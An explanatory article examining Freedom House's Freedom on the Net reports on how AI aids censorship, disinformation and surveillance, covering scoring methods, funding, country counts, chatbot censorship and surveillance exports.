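# Freedom House on AI and Repression: The Freedom on the Net Reports

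## Freedom House and how it measures internet freedom

Freedom House is a nonprofit in Washington that promotes democracy and human rights. Eleanor Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie founded it in 1941. Its flagship index, Freedom in the World, rates countries on political rights and civil liberties. A newer yearly report, Freedom on the Net, rates them on human rights online: whether people can get a connection, what governments block or delete, who goes to prison over a post, and how closely the state watches people online. It began as a pilot in 2009 and launched fully in 2011. Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025) describes the optimism of those years, when online platforms had helped protesters in Iran and then in the Arab Spring.

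Each edition scores countries from 0 to 100, with 100 the freest, and includes a main essay in which Freedom House staff describe the year's global trends. AI became the subject of that essay in Freedom House's *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where Allie Funk, Adrian Shahbaz and Kian Vesteinsson argued that AI makes censorship, surveillance and disinformation easier, faster, cheaper and more effective. Vesteinsson and Grant Baker wrote the 2025 essay, and Vesteinsson alone wrote the one published in October 2026. Formerly a senior research analyst, he was by then deputy director of research, according to Hendrix's *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (2026).

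The scores and the essays are based on different evidence, and the best-known AI figures come from the essays.

### How a country gets its score

Each edition of Freedom on the Net covers twelve months, from June to the following May. Scorers answer 21 questions, called indicators, about each country during that period. Five concern obstacles to access, such as high prices, shutdowns and state control of service providers, and are worth 25 points in total. Eight concern limits on content and are worth 35 points. The other eight concern violations of user rights, such as surveillance, prison sentences and physical attacks, and are worth 40 points. Each indicator is worth between 3 and 6 points. The points add up to a score out of 100, and a higher score means a freer internet. Freedom House labels a country Free at 70 or above, Partly Free from 40 to 69, and Not Free below 40. Before the 2019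 edition, the scale was reversed, and higher scores meant less freedom.

The indicators have nearly 100 subquestions, which are not scored. Researchers use them as a guide to what to consider, and some will not apply to a given country.

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* describes how scoring worked up to the 2024 edition. For each country, staff invited at least one outside researcher or organisation and trained them in the method. These contributors wrote a full narrative report and proposed draft scores, then attended a regional review meeting where participants criticised the drafts against common coding guidelines and adjusted them. Staff then edited the reports and reviewed all the scores again to keep them comparable. More than 85 analysts and advisers contributed to the 2023 edition. The researchers for 19 countries, including China, Russia, India and Saudi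 Arabia, chose to remain anonymous.

Comparing countries matters as much as local knowledge. A specialist on Vietnam has no special reason to know what separates a score of 2 from a 3 in Hungary, so someone has to look at both countries.

### Where AI enters the score

None of the 21 indicators is about AI, though the subject comes up in three subquestions of the 2023 checklist. Only the subquestion on surveillance uses the words "artificial intelligence".

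| Indicator | Points | Subquestion that touches AI | Subquestions in the indicator | Even share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1, blocking and filtering | 0–6 | Does the state acquire advanced technology to automate or widen censorship? | 5 | 1.2 |
| B5, manipulation of online information | 0–4 | Do officials or others covertly use people, companies or automated systems to amplify favoured narratives? | 6 | 0.67 |
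| C5, state surveillance | 0–6 | Do state bodies use AI for online surveillance without appropriate oversight? | 10 | 0.6 |

The last column is hypothetical, since it assumes that all subquestions count equally and Freedom House does not weight them. Under that assumption, a government that went from a clean record to the worst possible conduct on all three in a single year, and changed nothing else, would lower its country's score by 1.2 + 0.67 + 0.6, or about 2.5 points out of 100. One new system for scanning social media would lower it by 0.6. Scorers use whole points, so the actual change would be one point or none.

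A scorer could deduct more points after deciding that an AI system had changed everything. The maximum deduction would be 16 points, the full value of the three indicators, and it would require blocking, manipulation and surveillance all to fall from full marks to zero in one year because of AI. In practice, scores are more likely to hit the bottom of the scale, because the governments with the strongest motive to automate censorship often censor heavily already. A country that scores 0 out of 6 for blocking cannot lose more points on that indicator, even if AI makes its censors twice as efficient.

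For scale, the United States lost three points in the 2025 edition. During the period covered, its government detained foreign nationals over nonviolent online expression, and its regulators threatened or opened politicised investigations of media and technology companies.

Freedom House has since edited the checklist slightly. By 2025, indicator B3 listed generative AI systems (those that produce text, images, audio or video on request) among the services that a law might require to restrict content. Indicator B5 now covers automated systems that generate favoured narratives as well as those that amplify them. The current methodology page omits a C5 subquestion about local police, leaving nine subquestions, one of which concerns AI. AI can also lower a score without being named. For example, a law that makes platforms liable for users' posts may push them to automate removal, and the scorers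 would count that law under B2, the indicator on forced deletion.

For these reasons, readers cannot identify an AI trend from the scores. The closest indicator is B5, which Freedom House reported in 2025 had declined more consistently over fifteen years than any other. But B5 also covers paid commenters, pressure on editors and bribes to website owners, and most of those fifteen years had passed before convincing AI fakes were cheap to make.

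### Where the AI country counts come from

So Freedom House created a separate source for the AI findings in *Freedom on the Net 2023*. The report counts 16 countries where generative AI was used in disinformation and 22 with laws that require or encourage automated removal of speech. These headline figures are not part of any score.

According to a note on sources at the end of the 2023 edition, Freedom House identified several ways in which AI had worsened digital repression and collected information on them across the 70 countries. Some of the information came from the country reports by outside authors. Freedom House staff added their own research and drew on other monitors, including the AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms involving AI; the analysis firm Graphika, which studies influence campaigns; and the Open Observatory of Network Interference, which measures website blocking.

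Unlike a score, a count of this kind records only whether a practice was documented in a country, so one case counts the same as a hundred. Operations that nobody exposed are missing, which is why the report uses the words "at least", and countries with busy journalists and researchers are more likely to appear. The regional meetings reviewed scores, but the note does not describe a similar review for the counts. The counts can establish that a practice existed in a certain number of countries, but not how much of it there was or how well it worked.

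### Who pays

Until 2025, Freedom House got most of its funding from the US government. Its *Financial Statements* (2026) list $64.1 million in federal grants for the year to June 2025, or 91 percent of revenue. The year before, federal grants were $80.0 million, which the Reuters reporter Laurie Chen gave as 88 percent.

These figures cover the whole organisation, which spent most of its money on programmes abroad, such as emergency help for activists and grants to local groups. Research and publications accounted for about $4 million of the $71.6 million it spent in the year to June 2025. Freedom in the World takes no government funding, but a multiyear State Department grant covered half of Freedom on the Net's annual budget. According to the accounts, the organisation also spent about $76,000 of Dutch foreign ministry money on Freedom on the Net that year.

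The 2023 edition lists the State Department's human rights bureau and the Dutch ministry among its donors, along with Amazon, Google, Verizon, the Internet Society, the Dutch Postcode Lottery and several foundations. In that edition, Freedom House says that donors do not influence its research priorities, findings or recommendations.

Outsiders cannot easily check such a declaration, but they can compare the findings with the donors' interests. Amazon and Google build AI systems, yet the 2023 key findings blame an overreliance on corporate self-regulation for leaving people's rights exposed, a conclusion a technology company is unlikely to have requested. On anticensorship technology, however, the advice coincides with a donor's interest. Proton, which sells a virtual private network, a tool for getting round censorship, helped to pay for the 2025 edition. The 2026 essay calls for investment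 in anticensorship technology, and the general manager of Proton VPN sat on the panel at its launch. This is not evidence of influence, since an organisation with Freedom House's views would presumably favour such tools anyway.

### The aid freeze of 2025

On 20 January 2025 an executive order froze US foreign assistance. By late February the State Department had terminated 5,800 awards of USAID, the government's aid agency, and 4,100 of its own grants, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Trump Administration Guts Foreign Aid* (2025). The freeze ended more than 80 percent of the programmes and activities that Freedom House ran in over 140 countries. The organisation laid off a large part of its staff and halted Nations in Transit, its long-running study of democracy in Central and Eastern Europe and Eurasia. The State Department also terminated the Freedom on the Net grant, which had supplied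 half the project's budget. Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2025) gives the date as 4 March.

The 2025 edition still covered 72 countries, but Freedom House changed how it produced the report, citing budget constraints. Staff did the research instead of outside country authors, reviewed the scores, and then consulted independent experts on the scores for a majority of the countries. Short summaries of key developments replaced the full narrative reports, and experts reviewed only some of the summaries. The acknowledgements name 19 outside experts or groups, plus anonymous ones from Bangladesh, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and Russia. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports the same reductions in the 2026 edition and attributes them to the US cuts.

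Through 2024, scores began with an outside author's draft and went through a regional meeting. From 2025, staff scored countries without these steps but used the same questions and guidelines, so large changes in a score should still reflect real changes in internet freedom. A change of a point or two across the 2025 switch is weaker evidence of a real change than the same difference between 2022 and 2023.

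### 38 countries and a "global" decline

The sample then shrank to 38 countries in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), which describes coverage of the other 34 as paused. The paper gives no reason for the pause, but the same note includes a request for donations, which suggests a lack of money but doesn't confirm it.

Freedom on the Net has always covered a selection of countries. Freedom House's *FOTN 2014 Methodology and Checklist* (2014) covered 60, which the organisation called a representative sample by geography, economic development and level of freedom. By 2025 the selection had grown to 72 countries with 89 percent of the world's internet users, so it could fairly be called global, at least by share of users rather than number of countries.

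In the 2026 essay, Vesteinsson still writes that global internet freedom declined, for the 16th consecutive year. Scores fell in 16 countries, rose in 8 and stayed the same in 14. Each country is compared with its own earlier score, so the smaller sample did not create the decline. But if gains had outnumbered declines by nine among the 34 missing countries, the overall count would have shown more gains than declines. That is unlikely, given that declines outnumbered gains by ten across all 72 countries the year before, but this is an extrapolation, whereas the 2025 edition had a measurement. Freedom House also chose the 38 countries partly to show different types of internet controls, so the sample may overrepresent countries where something dramatic was happening. The data support the narrower claim that declines outnumbered gains two to one in the 38 countries assessed.

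Changes in coverage affect country counts more than scores, because the counts depend on how many countries are examined. Freedom on the Net 2023 reported a record 55 countries in which people faced legal repercussions for online expression. Freedom on the Net 2025 reported a record 57 in which people were arrested or imprisoned for it. Coverage had grown from 70 countries to 72, so the share barely changed, from 78.6 percent to 79.2 percent. Counts from the 2026 edition can be compared with these figures only if the older counts are recalculated for the same 38 countries. Coverage also affects a figure quoted by Hendrix and Jahangir, that only 9.1 percent of internet users live in countries the index rates Free, because it omits users in free countries outside the sample.

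### Is the measure biased?

*Freedom Is Not Free License* (2020), the most pointed published attack on Freedom on the Net, argued that the index was too hard on the United States and that the State Department should stop funding it unless it changed. Robert Atkinson and Michael McLaughlin wrote the paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. Their complaint is nearly the opposite of what readers might suspect of an organisation that took most of its income from the US government, which is that it goes easy on the United States and its allies.

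Atkinson and McLaughlin mainly object that Freedom House treats ordinary law enforcement as repression. They cite a question on whether people face penalties for online activities, on which the United States got 4 points out of 6, and ask whether nobody should go to prison for hacking a bank account. But under Freedom House's methodology, states may restrict some rights if the restriction is necessary, proportionate and open to appeal. The question in the 2023 checklist also refers particularly to activities that international human rights standards protect. Atkinson and McLaughlin quoted the question without that qualification.

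The critics are more persuasive about policy disputes. The United States lost points over mergers between telecoms companies and over the independence of its communications regulator, which had just repealed rules on net neutrality, the principle that providers should treat all traffic alike. People who care equally about free speech disagree about such rules. ITIF also objects that the American chapter's author had worked at New America, a think tank that takes positions on these issues. Regional review was supposed to correct for an author's leanings, but reviewers who share those leanings are unlikely to notice them. The 2025 list of experts is more mixed and includes people from both the libertarian Cato Institute and the liberal Brennan Center for Justice.

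ITIF's critique lists the United States' scores on seven indicators, on which it lost a total of 12 points. Restoring all 12 points would move the United States, already ranked 7th of 65 countries, higher among the democracies. It would barely change the gap between the United States and China, and ITIF does not dispute that China severely limits internet freedom. The objection matters mainly for rankings near the top of the table and for small yearly changes there.

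ITIF also questions the United States' score for manipulation of online information (B5), a point that bears directly on AI. The country received 2 points out of 4, largely because of foreign disinformation campaigns, and ITIF asks why it should lose points for what Russia did. Freedom House replies in its methodology that it rates the freedoms people actually enjoy, regardless of who is responsible for their condition. That is a defensible thing to measure, but it means that a low B5 score does not show that a country's own government manipulated information, with or without AI.

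Some results in recent editions fit poorly with the theory that Freedom on the Net is lenient towards US allies. Kenya, a close US partner, had the largest decline of 2025, Germany had one of the steepest declines among Free countries that year, and Jordan had one of the larger declines of 2026. The State Department was also still funding the report during the three successive years of US decline that ITIF objected to. But these cases don't settle the question, because an ally's score could fall and still be too high. A proper test would compare countries with the same measured conduct, such as the same number of blocked news sites or hours of shutdown, and check whether allies score higher. The funding argument, whatever its merits, applies more strongly to Freedom on the Net than to Freedom in the World, which took no government money.

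Such a test would work for only part of the index. Engineers can time a shutdown or detect a blocked site, but no instrument measures self-censorship or a regulator's independence, so the index relies on informed judgement for those. The standards behind that judgement can drift over time. If scorers in 2026 are more alert to manipulation than scorers in 2011 were, the same conduct may now lose a country an extra point, and some of the long decline would reflect a change in the scorers. The coding guidelines and the final comparison of scores are meant to prevent this, but the loss of the regional meetings removed one of the checks. The worst cases do not depend on fine judgement, since a shutdown such as Iran's in 2026, which lasted about 88 days, can be timed. Scoring AI-driven manipulation depends on it heavily, because a scorer must decide whether a campaign was covert, whether automation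 played a part in it, and how much it mattered to public debate.

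## The 2023 findings on AI disinformation and censorship

In 2023 Freedom House described AI as an amplifier of existing repression, and its figures show how much governments still relied on older methods. The table lists how many of the 70 countries in the report had at least one documented case of each practice between June 2022 and May 2023.

| Practice | Countries | Share of the 70 |
|---|---|---|
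| Progovernment commentators covertly manipulate online discussion | 47 | 67% |
| Authorities force the removal of content | 45 | 64% |
| Authorities block websites with political, social or religious content | 41 | 59% |
| Laws push platforms towards automated removal of speech | 22 | 31% |
| Authorities block social media platforms | 22 | 31% |
| Someone uses generative AI to distort political or social information | 16 | 23% |
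| Authorities restrict internet connections | 16 | 23% |

The totals match by coincidence, and the lists behind them differ. Covert commentators, many of them paid, appeared in about three times as many countries as AI fakes. The number of countries with such commentators had doubled in a decade. The reports' coverage grew only from 60-odd countries to 70 over the same period, far too little to explain the doubling.

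### AI fakes in 16 countries

The figure of 16 covers text, images and audio. ChatGPT came out partway through the twelve months, so the count reflects a period when generative AI was still new to most propagandists.

Freedom House's essay does not list all 16 countries; the country data is in a spreadsheet attached to the web edition. Menos Fios, an Angolan technology news site, named six of the 16: Brazil, Canada, China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The essay describes clear cases in Nigeria, Pakistan and Venezuela, which makes nine. The list may also include India and Ethiopia, where people disputed whether recordings were genuine, and Kyrgyzstan, where one group reportedly paid $350,000 for an AI-generated network that created 150 fake profiles a day.

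Venezuela is the clearest example of a state spreading AI fakes. In early 2023, Venezuelan state media outlets posted videos from a nonexistent international news channel, in which computer-generated anchors delivered progovernment coverage of the economy. The videos were made with software from Synthesia, a company that combines machine learning with footage of paid actors. Freedom House at first wrote that Synthesia had created the broadcast. In November 2023 it corrected the essay to say that clients had used the company's tool, and that Synthesia said this violated its terms of service. The corrected essay still introduces the case by claiming that AI companies are "being enlisted" for state-linked campaigns. That seems too strong, since a subscriber can make such a video without anyone at the company agreeing to help.

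Graphika linked the same software to Wolf News, another invented channel, which promoted the Chinese Communist Party to Americans. The videos were of poor quality, and few people saw them.

During Nigeria's February 2023 elections, an AI-manipulated audio clip spread on social media that appeared to capture an opposition presidential candidate planning to rig the vote. Freedom House does not say who made the clip. It says the clip risked inflaming partisan hatred and doubts about the electoral system, but gives no evidence that it did. The election also involved an older form of disinformation, in which influencers took money, reportedly as much as $45,000 in one case, to spread false stories linking candidates with militant or separatist groups.

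A politician can also benefit from AI without anyone making a fake. In April 2023, leaked recordings from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu captured Palanivel Thiagarajan, a prominent figure in the state's ruling party, disparaging colleagues. Thiagarajan called the clips machine-generated, but independent researchers concluded that at least one was authentic. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a speaker can dismiss a real recording as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. A dispute in Ethiopia was harder to resolve. State-affiliated media released audio that supposedly tied a militia to a killing, an organisation reported that AI had manipulated the audio, and a fact-checking group then accused that organisation of being fake.

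Most of the cases in the essay do not involve a government. Accounts affiliated with the Trump and DeSantis campaigns shared AI-generated content against each other in the contest for the Republican nomination. One video mixed three fabricated images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the unpopular face of the federal response to COVID-19, with three real photographs. In Pakistan, former prime minister Imran Khan, then in conflict with the military, shared an AI-generated video of a woman facing riot police. The figure of 16 is therefore the number of countries where somebody used AI to mislead. It is weak evidence of AI's *repressive* power, because an opposition politician's fake may deceive voters without repressing anyone.

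Freedom House thinks 16 is probably an undercount, because journalists and fact-checkers struggle to tell whether content came from AI, partly because many AI companies do not require labels. The same difficulty can also cause overcounting, as when someone mistakes a genuine recording for a fake. Missed cases are probably more common, though, since a fake has to attract attention before anyone checks it. Freedom House also notes that governments take time to adopt new tools and that the early tools worked best in English, which are both reasons to expect that the true number was low in 2023 and would rise later.

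### From a warning to a "minimal impact"

The 2023 key findings warned that generative AI "threatens to supercharge" disinformation. The next edition, *The Struggle for Trust Online* (Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker, 2024), could test this warning because 41 of the 72 countries it covered held or prepared for national elections between June 2023 and May 2024. It found that people frequently used generative AI to mislead. For instance, a network of accounts in Rwanda spread AI-generated messages and images in support of President Paul Kagame. But the report concluded from the available evidence that AI-assisted disinformation had "a minimal impact on electoral outcomes".

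They cite two pieces of evidence. The first comes from the European Digital Media Observatory, an independently run network that the EU set up. It found generative AI in only about 4 percent of the false and misleading narratives it detected in June 2024, the month of the European Parliament elections. Some fakes must have escaped notice, but for the true share to be as high as a quarter, the network would have to have missed AI in more than one in five of the narratives it classed as free of it. But because the figure is a share of narratives, a fake that reached millions counts the same as one that hardly anyone saw.

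The other evidence comes from OpenAI, which reported in May 2024 that it had disrupted influence campaigns linked to China, Iran, Israel and Russia. The campaigns had used ChatGPT as one part of more conventional operations and attracted little engagement. OpenAI has an interest in reporting that its product did little damage, and it can observe only campaigns that use its service. Neither source measured votes, and Funk and colleagues acknowledge a major research gap in detecting such campaigns and their use of AI. X widened that gap when it banned nearly all automated data collection in September 2023, and Meta widened it further when it shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024.

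The conclusion is still plausible, because generative AI makes content easier to produce but does not supply an audience. During Turkey's 2023 elections, a video of crudely spliced clips falsely showed an outlawed Kurdish militant group supporting the opposition candidate. President Erdoğan promoted it as substantially true while appearing to admit that someone might have doctored it. His endorsement and a large progovernment media system had already given the video an audience, so a better fake would have added little.

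Candidates also used AI openly. Prabowo Subianto, who won Indonesia's presidency, adopted a cuddly AI-generated avatar that appealed to younger voters and helped obscure credible allegations of human rights abuses during his military career. The avatar's appeal didn't depend on voters mistaking it for a real person, so a search for deceptive fakes would miss it. Other uses helped people get around censorship. In Pakistan, Khan's party used an AI avatar to deliver speeches he had written in prison, and the Belarusian opposition created an AI candidate that could speak to voters without risk of arrest.

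By the 2025 edition, AI was doing more of the routine work of spreading disinformation. Before Ghana's election in December 2024, automated accounts on several platforms posted messages written with ChatGPT in support of the governing New Patriotic Party, according to OpenAI's disclosures. The party lost, but that alone doesn't show that the posts had no effect. Freedom House saw a more dangerous use of AI after a terrorist attack in Kashmir in April 2025, when government-linked influencers and commenters in India and Pakistan posted waves of inflammatory AI-generated content that drowned out reliable news. The two nuclear-armed states fought briefly that May, and in such a crisis a false report can matter even if it misleads people for only a few hours. The "minimal impact" finding covers only elections. But Freedom House gives no measure of how many people saw the content or whether it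 affected either government's decisions.

Freedom House attributes the fifteen-year fall in the score for manipulation of online information mainly to older methods, such as paid commenters and networks of automated accounts. Some countries have improved. Angola, where a private company ran accounts supporting the ruling party in 2022, gained slightly in the 2025 edition because such efforts appeared less common.

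The liar's dividend has since gained legal backing in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, which made it a crime to spread AI-generated disinformation, with an exception for journalism. In May 2026 authorities arrested two online journalists under the law, apparently for covering a video of gang members who alleged that the governor was corrupt. The governor dismissed the video as AI-generated, and Vesteinsson does not say whether it was. The arrests went further than the Thiagarajan case, in which he could only ask the public to disbelieve a recording.

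None of the later main essays updates the 2023 figure of 16 countries. The closest is the 2024 finding that covert progovernment commentators were active in at least 21 of the 41 countries with elections, but this concerns a different practice in a different group of countries. The examples suggest that the use of AI has spread since 2023, but the essays don't show how far.

### Laws that push platforms to automate

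Between June 2022 and May 2023, at least 22 countries had laws that required social media companies to moderate content with automated systems, either explicitly or through tight deadlines for removing banned material. The figure is 21 in the key findings on the web, but 22 in the body of the same page and in the printed edition. Freedom House discusses India, Vietnam and Nigeria. Indonesia also fits the description, because its Ministerial Regulation 5 requires quick removal of broad categories of speech, but the essay mentions Indonesia only in connection with blocking.

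India has the most direct mandate. Freedom House says India's IT Rules require large platforms to use AI-based tools against broad types of content, such as speech that could undermine public order or morality, and against anything officials have already ordered removed. In early 2023 the government ordered YouTube and Twitter to restrict a BBC documentary about communal violence that took place in Gujarat when Narendra Modi was the state's chief minister. The order also meant the platforms had to scan for other posts sharing the film, so officials did not need to find each new copy or issue another order. Allie Funk told TIME that this was "censorship in perpetuity".

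Vietnam first pressured companies indirectly to automate content removal. Under regulations from August 2022, the Ministry of Public Security can block a platform that fails to remove "toxic" content within one day of a notice. Freedom House argues that companies can meet this deadline only through automation. Whether they need it depends on the number of notices, since a small team can review ten posts in a day but not a hundred thousand. The question soon mattered less in Vietnam, because the authorities explicitly demanded that companies use AI.

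In Nigeria, a code of practice from October 2022 gives companies 48 hours to remove content after a notice from a government agency. Nigeria's government had earlier blocked Twitter for seven months after the platform deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari appeared to threaten separatists with violence. Freedom House could not establish how far the authorities had enforced the code since the election of Buhari's successor in February 2023. Its total counts Nigeria and India equally, even though India's government had used its powers against a specific film and Nigeria's code may have changed very little.

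The count therefore measures legal pressure, not whether AI systems removed any posts. Freedom House also does not report how many copies of the BBC film the platforms caught by scanning. Large platforms use automated moderation even where no law requires it, so removals might look similar in some countries without a mandate. Checking this would require detailed records from the companies, which were becoming scarcer. X, for example, paused its reports to Lumen, a public database of government removal orders.

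Freedom House worries about automation in particular because it could ease the "digital dictator's dilemma", in which censorship protects a ruler from criticism but angers the people who notice it. When Nigeria's government blocked Twitter, Nigerians could see that it was gone and whom to blame. When a company's software deletes a post, the author may never learn whether the state wanted it removed or the company was applying its own rules. Automation could therefore give a government much of the benefit of censorship with less political backlash.

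Blunt censorship did not become less common in the following year, as it should have if governments were already making that trade. Funk and colleagues still counted 41 countries that blocked websites, and the number that blocked whole platforms rose from 22 to 25, with two countries added to the coverage. One year is a short test, and there might have been even more blocking without AI. But events in Iran suggest why rulers keep the older tools. Iran's technically advanced censorship system could not cope with the mass protests that began in September 2022, and the authorities cut off service. People can also evade filters more easily by inventing new language, as Chinese protesters did that November with hashtags that referred to blank sheets of paper.

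Freedom House's later main essays do not update the figure of 22 either. Individual rules have become stricter. In February 2026, India cut its deadline for content flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to 3. Democracies can also meet the definition. Brazil's electoral court issued rules in February 2024 that require platforms to remove "notoriously false" election posts immediately, and Funk and colleagues warn that this could encourage excessive removal.

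### Chatbots and AI sovereignty

Besides using automated moderation to control what people post, censors can restrict what people learn from chatbots. A model trained on the global internet has learned from material that a censor has spent years keeping out of the country. In February 2023, Chinese regulators ordered the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group to ensure that their services gave no access to ChatGPT. Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese store to comply with local rules. Vietnamese officials warned citizens against using ChatGPT.

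China then allowed domestic chatbots under strict conditions. According to Freedom House, companies must ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data, as the Communist Party defines those terms, and their products' answers must adhere to "core socialist values." The internet regulator approved 41 suppliers of generative AI services in June 2023, just after the period the edition covered, and companies released five chatbots to the public that August.

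Three Freedom House researchers illustrated the 2023 result with a comparison that Democracy Digest reproduced. Asked what happened in China in 1989, ChatGPT described the army's massacre of protesters around Tiananmen Square. Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, replied that it had no "relevant information". A single question shows that Ernie censored this subject, but not how many others it avoided or where the censorship took place. The model may never have learned about the massacre, its developers may have trained it to refuse, or a separate filter may have intercepted the answer. A foreign company that runs a copy of a Chinese model on its own computers avoids the filter but keeps any censorship introduced in training. To distinguish these causes, a tester would have to ask many questions, in Chinese and other languages, of both the public service and a copy of the model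 without the filter.

Two years later the concern had widened to AI sovereignty, the aim of keeping AI models, data and computing under national control. Freedom House accepts that governments have good reasons to want this, including security, economic growth and models that work in local languages, but it fears that authoritarian governments will use AI sovereignty projects to build censorship into the models. In Vietnam, which had a surge of AI investment in 2025, a Politburo member presented it as a way to affirm "historical sovereignty" in the digital realm. In Thailand, which heavily censors criticism of the monarchy, a state agency released Pathumma, a language model trained to understand Thai context and culture. Russia and Belarus announced a joint plan in June 2025 for AI based on "fundamental and traditional values", which both governments also use to justify restricting access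 to the global internet.

Most of this evidence consists of announcements. Freedom House gives no example of Pathumma refusing a question about the king, and writes of a "clear risk" that such projects will confuse culture with censorship. The projects are also less sovereign than the word implies, since many depend on chips or cloud services from American or Chinese companies. The fear is reasonable for states that censor heavily, because rules in China and Vietnam already required chatbots to follow the party line. That precedent is less informative about Brazil or India, where civil society groups were pressing for safeguards while the governments were still planning their investments.

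Iran's project has the most obvious link to isolation. The government announced a national AI platform in March 2025, and a senior scientist who worked on it said it was designed to work even if the country lost its connection to the global internet. Such a domestic chatbot could make a shutdown easier for a government to sustain, because people and businesses would keep a useful service while losing access to outside information. Vesteinsson describes Iran's long 2026 shutdown in detail but does not mention the AI platform, so whether the platform worked and how it answered questions about the war remain unknown.

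## Surveillance, facial recognition and China's exports

In 2023 Freedom House said AI makes surveillance, among other forms of repression, cheaper and more effective, but it published less evidence for this than for disinformation or censorship, which each had their own chapter. The key findings give country counts for those two subjects but none for AI surveillance. A chart in the same edition lists six human rights that AI can harm, and surveillance tools appear under four of them: privacy, free expression, due process, and freedom of association and assembly. The essay's account of Myanmar is one example of a state tracking its critics by a method that needed no AI. Soldiers and informants shared information about dissidents in Telegram groups, and the authorities used it to find and detain them.

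Most of the evidence is in older editions and the country reports. The 2018 edition covered Chinese exports, and the 2019 edition covered software that monitors social media. AI surveillance counts in the scores only as one subquestion of a six-point indicator.

### What China taught and sold

In *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*, Shahbaz (2018) argued that China was spreading its own way of controlling the internet. Chinese officials had held training sessions or seminars on new media or information management with representatives of 36 of the 65 countries the report covered. Chinese companies had installed internet or mobile network equipment in at least 38 countries. In 18 of the 65, companies such as Yitu, Hikvision and CloudWalk were combining AI with facial recognition to build systems that could identify threats to "public order".

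Only the figure of 18 concerns AI surveillance. Governments of all kinds want mobile networks. The seminars were more relevant to surveillance. At one two-week event in November 2017, visiting officials toured the headquarters of a company that offered a "positive energy public-opinion guidance system" and tools for tracking online criticism as it appeared. But a country could be counted for sending officials to a seminar even if they ignored everything they heard there.

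The sale Shahbaz describes in most detail is CloudWalk's agreement with Zimbabwe to build a national facial recognition database and monitoring system. Zimbabwe was to send China biometric data on millions of its people, who had no say in the deal. CloudWalk wanted the data to improve its results on darker skin, because facial recognition software makes more mistakes on faces unlike those it was trained on. The data would also make CloudWalk's product easier to sell elsewhere. Shahbaz reports that the agreement was signed but does not describe a working system.

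Vietnamese officials attended one of the seminars in April 2017, and in 2018 Vietnam introduced a cybersecurity law that closely resembled China's. Uganda and Tanzania also passed restrictive laws after Chinese companies and officials became more active in Africa. The resemblance between the Vietnamese and Chinese laws is evidence that the seminar influenced Vietnam, although a one-party communist state might have copied the law without attending one. The timing is much weaker evidence, because 55 percent of the countries in the sample had sent someone to the seminars. Shahbaz also counted 18 countries that had passed new laws or directives to increase surveillance since June 2017. Even if the seminars had no effect, about ten of those 18 would be expected to have attended, and Shahbaz doesn't say how many did.

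The 2025 edition contained stronger evidence of an export. Freedom House reported that leaked documents confirmed a Chinese company had exported the technology behind the Great Firewall, China's national censorship system, to several countries, including Myanmar. Unlike the seminar count, the leak shows that a particular technology reached a particular government. Myanmar's military regime, which also restricted anticensorship tools by law in January 2025, had been trying to crush dissent since its coup in 2021, so it probably already wanted to censor the internet before it bought the technology. The leak is evidence about blocking and filtering, and Freedom House does not say that the exported technology used AI.

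### Sellers outside China

Governments can also buy tools to monitor their critics from companies outside China. Shahbaz and Funk (2019) reported in *Social Media Surveillance* that the Israeli firms Verint and WebIntPro had sold monitoring software to Angola and Kenya. Kazakhstan reportedly paid $4.3 million for a tool from a company linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. Screenshots showed that the tool used deep learning to "detect materials that discredit the state". Companies from China, India, Israel, Italy, the United States and the United Kingdom, among other countries, were due to attend a 2020 trade show in Dubai.

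The US government also trained foreign officials to monitor social media. In September 2018, US Army personnel in North Carolina trained Philippine officials to develop a social media monitoring unit. The following April, Bangladesh's Rapid Action Battalion, a force infamous for killings and disappearances, received approval to travel to the United States for training on software that monitors social networks by location. If a Chinese seminar counts as exporting authoritarian methods, these sessions seem to count as well.

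Price may explain more of China's surveillance exports than ideology does. The Chinese company Semptian charged $1.5 million to $2.5 million to monitor the online activities of five million people, or 30 to 50 cents a person. That price can attract governments that do not admire the Chinese Communist Party. Democracies buy from China as well. DW (2018) listed Germany among the governments that had bought Chinese telecom and surveillance equipment, but it did not separate the two, so Germany may have bought only telecom equipment.

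China is still important. Shahbaz and Funk call it a leader in developing, using and exporting these tools, and a large supplier can lower prices for everyone. But the claim that China exports a *model* implies that its customers would have governed differently without it. Freedom House's counts show only where the suppliers were present. To test the claim, a researcher would have to compare similar governments with and without Chinese suppliers and see which monitored their citizens more.

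### How software watches social media

Freedom on the Net 2019 found that at least 40 of the 65 countries it assessed had advanced programmes for monitoring social media, and that 15 of those had started or expanded one in the previous year. In Asia, 13 of the 15 countries assessed had a programme in use or under development.

Such a system begins by collecting posts, profiles and metadata, such as the time and place of a post. Language software then searches the text for topics of interest and estimates the writer's attitude to them, such as whether a post about the president is hostile. Link analysis maps who is connected to whom, and other tools infer where a person has been or is likely to go. The system flags posts or people that match what the authorities are looking for, and an officer decides what to do. A person can come under suspicion through a contact alone. According to reports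 in March 2019, authorities in China held and questioned a Uighur man for three days after one of his WeChat contacts posted a location in Mecca.

Research cited by Shahbaz and Funk put the accuracy of language-processing tools at 70 to 80 percent, with particular trouble over slang and languages other than English. That is worse than it sounds when the thing being sought is rare. Suppose a tool is right 80 percent of the time and scans a million posts, of which 1,000 contain a real threat:

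| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real threats | 800 | 200 |
| 999,000 harmless posts | 199,800 | 799,200 |

Only about one flagged post in 250 would be a threat. The figures are hypothetical, but they help explain why Shahbaz and Funk found little if any public evidence that the technology beats less invasive methods of fighting serious crime. A government that mainly wants to frighten its critics has less reason to care about these errors, since they harm the innocent people it flags and may make them more cautious.

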